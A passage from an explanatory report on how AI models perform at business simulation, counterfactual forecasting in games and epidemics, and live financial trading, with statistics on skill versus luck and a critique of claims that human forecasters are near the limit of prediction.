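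One run of Gemini 4 Argon solved this problem by comparing customers. It had covered two of the six on day 2. By day 10 the other four had roughly halved their orders. The two covered customers had not, which in effect showed what would have happened to the others if they had been covered too, and the model covered them that morning.

Models often failed to act on what they had already written down, which credit assignment can't explain. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model recorded a forecast of demand for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that they should restock after a shortage, they raised their orders in only 8 of 50 cases. The business did better when the researchers replayed these cases with the planned orders, although spoilage and limited cash can justify smaller orders.

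### Practice and its limits

Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the simulator. They restored saved businesses between days 60 and 85 and had the model finish each quarter four times. An attempt earned a reward if it ended with more profit than the original run. After 64 attempts, they compared the trained and untrained models on a business neither had seen.

The trained model recognised that empty shelves hide demand about as often as the original model (86% of the time, against 85%). But it protected customers much more consistently, cancelling their cover once per quarter on average instead of 5.8 times. Both models had the same instructions to cover every customer from the first day.

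The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495 per quarter, but the effect on profit is uncertain because the $1,489 improvement has a standard error of $1,133. Protecting every customer was expensive because the trained model kept too little stock and bought emergency supplies on most days. It would have had to order earlier and manage its cash better to profit from keeping its customers.

Researchers at the company Oro AI designed SMB Bench's simulator, chose its tasks and wrote the programs that the models had to beat. They published the records of the runs, which outsiders can check. They based demand and prices on public data and consulted wholesalers, but they wrote the rules for how customers respond to shortfalls. Real customers may complain before they leave, which would make the cause easier to find. All six simulated businesses sell the same kind of goods, and the researchers selected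 the tasks because ignoring delayed effects in them was costly. The comparison doesn't include human buyers, so it can't show whether people would do better.

### Replaying a game with one change

Strategy games let researchers observe counterfactual outcomes, which they cannot observe in real history. The conditional questions that AI systems find difficult are about how likely one event is if another happens, which is different from whether one causes the other. Alexander gives the example of a bad economy that may lead voters to elect the Democrats and may stay bad afterwards. A forecaster would then be right to expect a bad economy if the Democrats win, even if their victory does no harm. Likewise, in the drug example, learning that a patient received the drug is a bad sign, even though giving it to them helps.

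A researcher can test a causal forecast by playing a saved game forward many times, with and without one change. In 2017 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed testing human forecasters this way on games of *Civilization*.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models, using two games and a simulated epidemic. They replayed each saved situation 1,000 times. The share of replays in which an event happens closely estimates its true chance, q, so they can score a forecast f as (f − q)². This removes the luck that makes a single Brier score noisy.

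In the epidemic, models forecast infections after part of a population of 5,000 received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But even without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same information.

In the strategy game *Freeciv*, Lee and colleagues told models about one event from later in the game and asked them to revise their forecasts of another. The questions were conditional, not causal. When the new fact mattered substantially, models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but often by the wrong amount, so on average their scores didn't improve. The researchers gave most models as little time to reason as the settings allowed, which may have lowered the scores.

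Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested causal forecasts in *Freeciv* directly. They edited saved games, for example by adding money to a civilisation's treasury, and compared what followed with an unedited copy. They also made placebo edits that should have had almost no effect. If d is the real effect of an edit and d̂ the predicted one, a model's score is

1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|.

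A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of no effect scores 0. A model that predicts a gain of 25 points when the real gain is 10 scores −0.5.

In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, so they would have done better to assume that the edits changed nothing. Most predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. GLM-5.3 best forecast quantities such as wealth and army size in unedited games, but scored −0.25 on the effects of edits.

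Lack of knowledge about the game explains much of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself and 0.13 when given software tools and a manual covering the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. Even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game could score at most about 0.39, because the replays differ by chance.

Forecasting skill was also a poor guide to the quality of advice. Li and colleagues had four models advise another model playing the game. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four, but plans made with its advice scored lower on average than plans the player reviewed by itself. Plans made with advice from Sol or Claude Opus 5 scored higher than the self-reviewed plans. Over longer games, Kimi K3's advice did raise the player's average score compared with no advice. Four advisers are too few to establish a general rule.

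Results from games may not carry over to real decisions. Li and colleagues had to modify *Freeciv* because several of its computer players' personality traits had little effect on their behavior. Lee and colleagues note that models saw only a written summary of each situation, so some errors were unavoidable. They add that nobody has yet tested whether training on simulations improves real forecasts.

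### Did any explanation predict the gap?

The lenient reading of Wei's argument best explains treatment choice. On this reading, delay matters only if it reduces the number of attempts that developers can score. Hospitals hold plenty of cases with known outcomes, but developers can use only a few of them to score a new policy. The outcomes version of data abundance also predicted that AI would have difficulty where trials are scarce, while the text version and the task-horizon explanation predicted that AI would keep pace. The sepsis studies fit the lenient reading and the outcomes version better, although they don't measure how fast AI is improving.

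Failures in the simulations are harder to explain. Developers can score any action there quickly and as often as they like, so the strict reading gives no reason to expect models to fail. The task-horizon explanation fits SMB Bench better, since its 90 days of connected decisions count as one long task. At an hour a morning, that task would take a person 90 hours, while the best models can now handle tasks of about half that length, or a working week. But models also often ordered the wrong amount of broccoli after forecasting demand for it, a decision that takes only minutes.

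None of the explanations predicted that models would identify a problem and then fail to act on it, because each treats a task as a single skill. Models can learn from text how shortages drive customers away, but the training experiment suggests they may need practice with scored decisions to act on that knowledge consistently. If so, the lenient reading could also explain this gap, since the leading models had the knowledge but no reported practice on this simulator.

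## Investment returns and the limits of prediction

Financial markets offer decades of prices and a vast amount of commentary to learn from, and the result of a one-day trade is known the next day. Yet AI has lost money in most public tests of short-term trading, which suggests that plentiful data and quick feedback are not enough. This may be because much of a price movement is impossible to predict, or because competing traders remove any pattern soon after someone finds it.

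### What nobody could have predicted

*Irreducible uncertainty* is the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict from the information available at the time. In the formula for the Brier score, it is the p(1 − p) term. Suppose the best possible forecast gives a share a 52% chance of rising tomorrow. The lowest possible average Brier score is then 0.2496, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

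Such a small edge can still be valuable to someone who uses it often. For example, a trader who gains or loses 1% every day and gains on 52% of days would make an average of 0.04% a day, or about 10% over a year of 252 trading days. The standard deviation would be 1% a day, so luck would affect any one day's result much more than skill. Over a year, the standard deviation would be about 16%, which is still larger than the average gain.

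Investors measure this balance with the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe asset, such as US Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If the trader's gains are all excess returns, the yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.63.

The ratio also determines how long it takes to tell skill from luck. If μ is the average yearly excess return, σ its standard deviation and T the number of years, the standard error of the measured average is σ/√T. The usual test statistic is therefore about

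t = μ / (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T.

A t of 2 means that the average is twice its standard error.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until t is expected to reach 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Even after that long, a skilled trader has only about a 50% chance of passing, because luck can also lower the result. For an 80% chance, the record must be about twice as long, or 32 years for a ratio of 0.5.

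A trader who is right on 52% of days learns the result of each trade overnight but needs ten years to show that the method works. Checking the account more often doesn't shorten the wait, because it adds no trades. A hundred independent bets a day would show the same edge in 25 days, but share prices tend to rise and fall together, so bets on a hundred shares amount to far fewer than a hundred independent bets. Noise can therefore delay verification of a method for years even when each result arrives within a day, which is why Wei's conditions for fast progress include a check with little noise.

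### Patterns that disappear when people use them

Competition makes markets hard in a different way. If a headline shows that a $100 share is worth $103, traders who see it first buy until the price is close to $103. Anyone who reads the headline later can judge the company's value correctly and still earn nothing, because the price already reflects that value. Heart disease is different because one doctor's accurate forecast doesn't make the same information less useful to the next.

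For the same reason, good forecasters can be poor traders. In a tournament, a system that copies the crowd's forecast gets a good score, but in a market it only pays costs. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, p is the event's true chance, m the contract's price and c the cost of trading, the expected profit is

p − m − c.

If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 60 cents, and the event's true chance is 62%, a trading cost of 2 cents removes the whole advantage. Very few ForecastBench entrants seemed to forecast better than the market price, so there was little advantage to trade on even before costs. Competition can also keep progress from showing up in returns, because if every trader gets a better model, prices become more accurate but traders don't necessarily earn more.

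Markets are partly predictable. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) reviewed more than fifty studies and found that language models' readings of news, company filings and earnings calls can predict returns in certain settings, and that news matters most over short periods. But many of these studies were inconsistent in reporting trading costs or how much money a strategy could invest before its own trades moved prices.

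Testing AI on company earnings instead of share prices is one way to separate competition from irreducible uncertainty. If AI can predict earnings but not returns, competition is the likelier obstacle. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models financial filings and analysts' forecasts and tests whether they can predict the direction of earnings estimates. ChatGPT got 68% right in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a Bloomberg article on AI trading carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). However, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the more common direction occurred, and Intelligent Alpha has a commercial interest in the result because it runs a fund based on language models.

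### Why old prices are a poor test

Investors usually test a strategy on past prices, but a language model may have memorized those prices in training. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study in which the Sharpe ratios of AI traders fell by 51% to 62% after the models' training cutoff.

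Careless dating of news has a similar effect. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched each headline with that day's closing price, even if the headline came out in the evening. With correct timing, the rule lost 0.07%.

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by testing only on recent months. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such test, on large US companies from March to July 2025, in which most AI traders failed to beat buying and holding the shares.

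### Skill or a rising market

Wang's own benchmark had more safeguards. Six small and medium-sized models traded 56 large US shares, with realistic costs, and each headline appeared only after its publication time. The models made decisions about once a week and could hold up to ten of these shares. The benchmark covered the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market from January to November 2026. In many runs the program also hid company names and dates.

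In 2026 the models' average returns on these disguised shares ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1%, partly because the models kept much of their money in cash. To allow for this, Wang estimated each portfolio's *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what it would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth shares. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, but this is weak evidence because a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes it unlikely that the models shared a useful skill.

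Wang also replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same industry on the same day. The models' choices ranked on average at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with an expected 50th for choices made without skill. All five models that traded actively preferred shares with good news, but a share's news score had almost no relation to its return over the next five days (a correlation of 0.004). Removing the headlines changed the total return by −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. In the 2026 data, prices did not measurably move any further in a headline's direction once an hour had passed. Competition would produce this result, but so would news that never affected returns.

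The models could have memorized the events of 2020 and 2022, which should have helped them, but they had no significant alpha in those years either. The tests did not include the strongest models available, so they can't rule out that a stronger model would do better.

Single results on the benchmark are also noisy. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random choices ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Among the 26 runs Wang started from, the typical 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide. The formula for t gives the same width, because a one-year record has a standard error of about 1, so its interval extends about 1.96 in each direction.

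### Trading with real money

Live tests prevent models from relying on outcomes that were in their training data, but these tests have lasted much less than a year. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), its first season gave six models $10,000 each to trade contracts linked to cryptocurrencies. The models received prices but no news, and could borrow to take positions of up to 20 times their stake. At that limit, a 5% move in the wrong direction loses the whole stake. In the second season, eight models traded tokens linked to US technology shares under four sets of instructions, with a separate $10,000 for each.

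*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi. For the last four weeks, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket. The last column of the table gives the Sharpe ratio a trader would need for the expected t-statistic to reach 2 in the time available.

| Contest | Length | Entrants | Result | Sharpe ratio needed |
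|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 17 days, autumn 2025 | 6 models | 2 made money, average −28% | 9.3 |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | About 2 weeks, late 2025 | 8 models, 32 accounts | 6 accounts made money, total down about a third | 10.2 |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days, early 2026 | 6 models | All lost between 16% and 31% | 5.1 |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | 28 days, early 2026 | 6 models, one of which never traded | Average −1.1% | 7.2 |

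A ratio of 5 or more is far beyond what investors normally achieve, so a profit in any of these contests would be very weak evidence of skill. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won the cryptocurrency season with a gain of 22%, while GPT-5 came last with a loss of 63%. Sina notes that the season lacked a comparison with the price of Bitcoin. Nof1 plans to add traders that buy and hold.

The rankings were also unstable. Grok 4.20 did best in Prediction Arena's first 34 days on Kalshi, losing only 4%, but lost another 16% in the remaining 23 days. Grok 4.1 Fast did worst in the first period, losing 27%, and then lost about 5% more. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found in a 50-day live test that doing well on US shares did not carry over to prediction markets. Either luck or skills that suit only one market would produce this pattern.

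The losses are more informative than the profits, because trading costs lower every result and do not average out. In the technology-share contest, Qwen traded 1,418 times under instructions that let it see its rivals' results, while Grok 4.20 traded 158 times and gained 35%. If each trade cost 0.1% of the account, 158 trades would use up 15% of it and 1,418 trades 76%. On prediction markets, the buying price is often 2 to 5 cents above the selling price, so a model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4%.

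Costs may also explain much of the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket. The models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi but only 481 in their shorter time on Polymarket. On Polymarket, they could also choose from the whole exchange instead of a fixed list. Choosing better markets might have helped, but Zhang and colleagues can't separate this effect from that of costs. Grok 4.20 lost 1.9% on Polymarket even though it won 71% of its settled positions there.

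Other contests had similar results. The blogger Jim Moran tracked 11 arenas for AI traders, and ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. The University of Hong Kong tested AI models in six weeks of live trading and found that taking more risk did not necessarily bring better results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested models live on shares and cryptocurrencies and found that the program around the model affected results more than the choice of model did.

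These arenas mostly test general models, not models that have practised trading with quick feedback, so they don't show that such practice would fail. Nof1 wants to use markets as a training ground, but as Sina points out, mistakes with real money are too expensive for a model to make them on the scale of ordinary training. Market feedback is quick but expensive, and the feedback-loop explanation requires feedback that is both quick and cheap.

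### Claims of large profits

Some companies say they have done far better. In July 2026 Alexander reported that the founder of Preseen claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a *market-neutral* portfolio, which is designed so that movements in the whole market have little effect on it. Alexander believes both claims, but they rest on what the founders told him, and he gives no trading records or audits to verify them.

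Survivorship is a reason for caution about investment returns. Among 1,000 traders with no skill, about 25 will have a t-statistic above 2 by luck. If their returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, the luckiest will probably beat the average by around 65 percentage points in one year. People hear about that trader, not the other 999. Losses are common, too. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the US midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) adds that most people on prediction markets compete against professional traders.

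Luck could in principle explain even the $2 million. A gambler with no skill who starts with $35 and bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million, because a higher chance would make the bets profitable on average. If 57,000 people each tried this with $35, at most one would succeed on average.

Skill is still a plausible explanation for Preseen's returns. Its bots have done well in Metaculus tournaments, where anyone can check the results, and one of them beat every human in a finance contest. Alexander also says that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and a profit spread over many independent bets is much less likely to be luck than one from a few large bets. For FutureSearch, we don't know how long the record is or how much the returns vary. If the 25% is a yearly figure with a standard deviation of 20%, the Sharpe ratio is 1.25 and a convincing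 record would take about two and a half years.

The Preseen founder's account also fits the competition explanation. When Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply its money as much again, the founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

Secrecy can make AI trading look less successful than it is. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge, and that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while" (quoted by ThinkAdvisor). Public contests may therefore miss the best systems, while companies looking for customers or investors have a reason to announce good results.

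### A ceiling on political forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea of irreducible uncertainty to politics. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation matters. But they argue that few real tasks are like chess, and that in many others some error is unavoidable because events are partly random. If trained people already make almost as few errors as possible, a better forecaster can barely improve on them.

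"AI as Normal Technology" therefore predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. The paper acknowledges that this prediction is imprecise because it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

The argument depends on geopolitical events being partly random, which few would dispute, and on skilled people being near the limit of prediction, which is hard to establish. Nobody observes the true chance p of a real event, so nobody can tell how much of a forecaster's Brier score comes from the avoidable error (f − p)². The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI that reads ten times as many local newspapers may be able to predict events that seem random to everyone else.

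Since the essay appeared, the best bots have closed most of their gap with Metaculus's professionals, and Wilson could not distinguish the remaining gap from zero. This result is equally consistent with the prediction and with steady progress that happened to reach the human level in 2026. At that level, scores that are about to level off look the same as scores that will keep rising.

Many of the questions in these contests are also outside the scope of the prediction. For example, the sports and climate questions that Good Judgment objected to provide little information about elections or wars.

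The forecasts themselves provide another test. If two forecasters have the same information and have both reached the limit, both will give the true chance, so their forecasts will be identical. If a and b are their forecasts and o is the outcome, the Brier score of their average is

½(a − o)² + ½(b − o)² − (a − b)²/4.

Two forecasters with equal scores can therefore always do better by averaging their forecasts, unless they already agree. In spring 2026 the head-to-head scores of the bots and professionals had a standard deviation of about 18 points. An 18-point difference arises when one side gives the actual outcome a 72% probability and the other gives it 60%. If their forecasts typically differed by that much, averaging them would improve the Brier score by about 0.004. In that case, at least one side had not reached the limit of prediction, though Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that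 0.004 is not a meaningful improvement. The bots also answered later than some of the professionals, so some of the disagreement may come from the bots having more recent news.

A fair test would use only new geopolitical questions and define in advance how large a lead counts as meaningful. It would also need a rule on whether people may use language models, which are no longer simple tools. A 5-point lead would reach twice its standard error after just over 50 questions if scores varied as they did in spring 2026.

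Alexander expects the trend to indicate by July 2027 whether human teams are already near the limit of prediction, and to settle the question by July 2028. If AI moves clearly ahead of human teams, they were not near the limit. If AI levels off, a shared ceiling becomes more likely, especially if different AI systems and human teams also converge on the same probabilities and further research no longer improves them. Levelling off alone would not be enough evidence, because a shortage of settled questions or slow feedback could also stop progress. In those cases, forecasters would still be making avoidable errors, and averaging their forecasts would still help.
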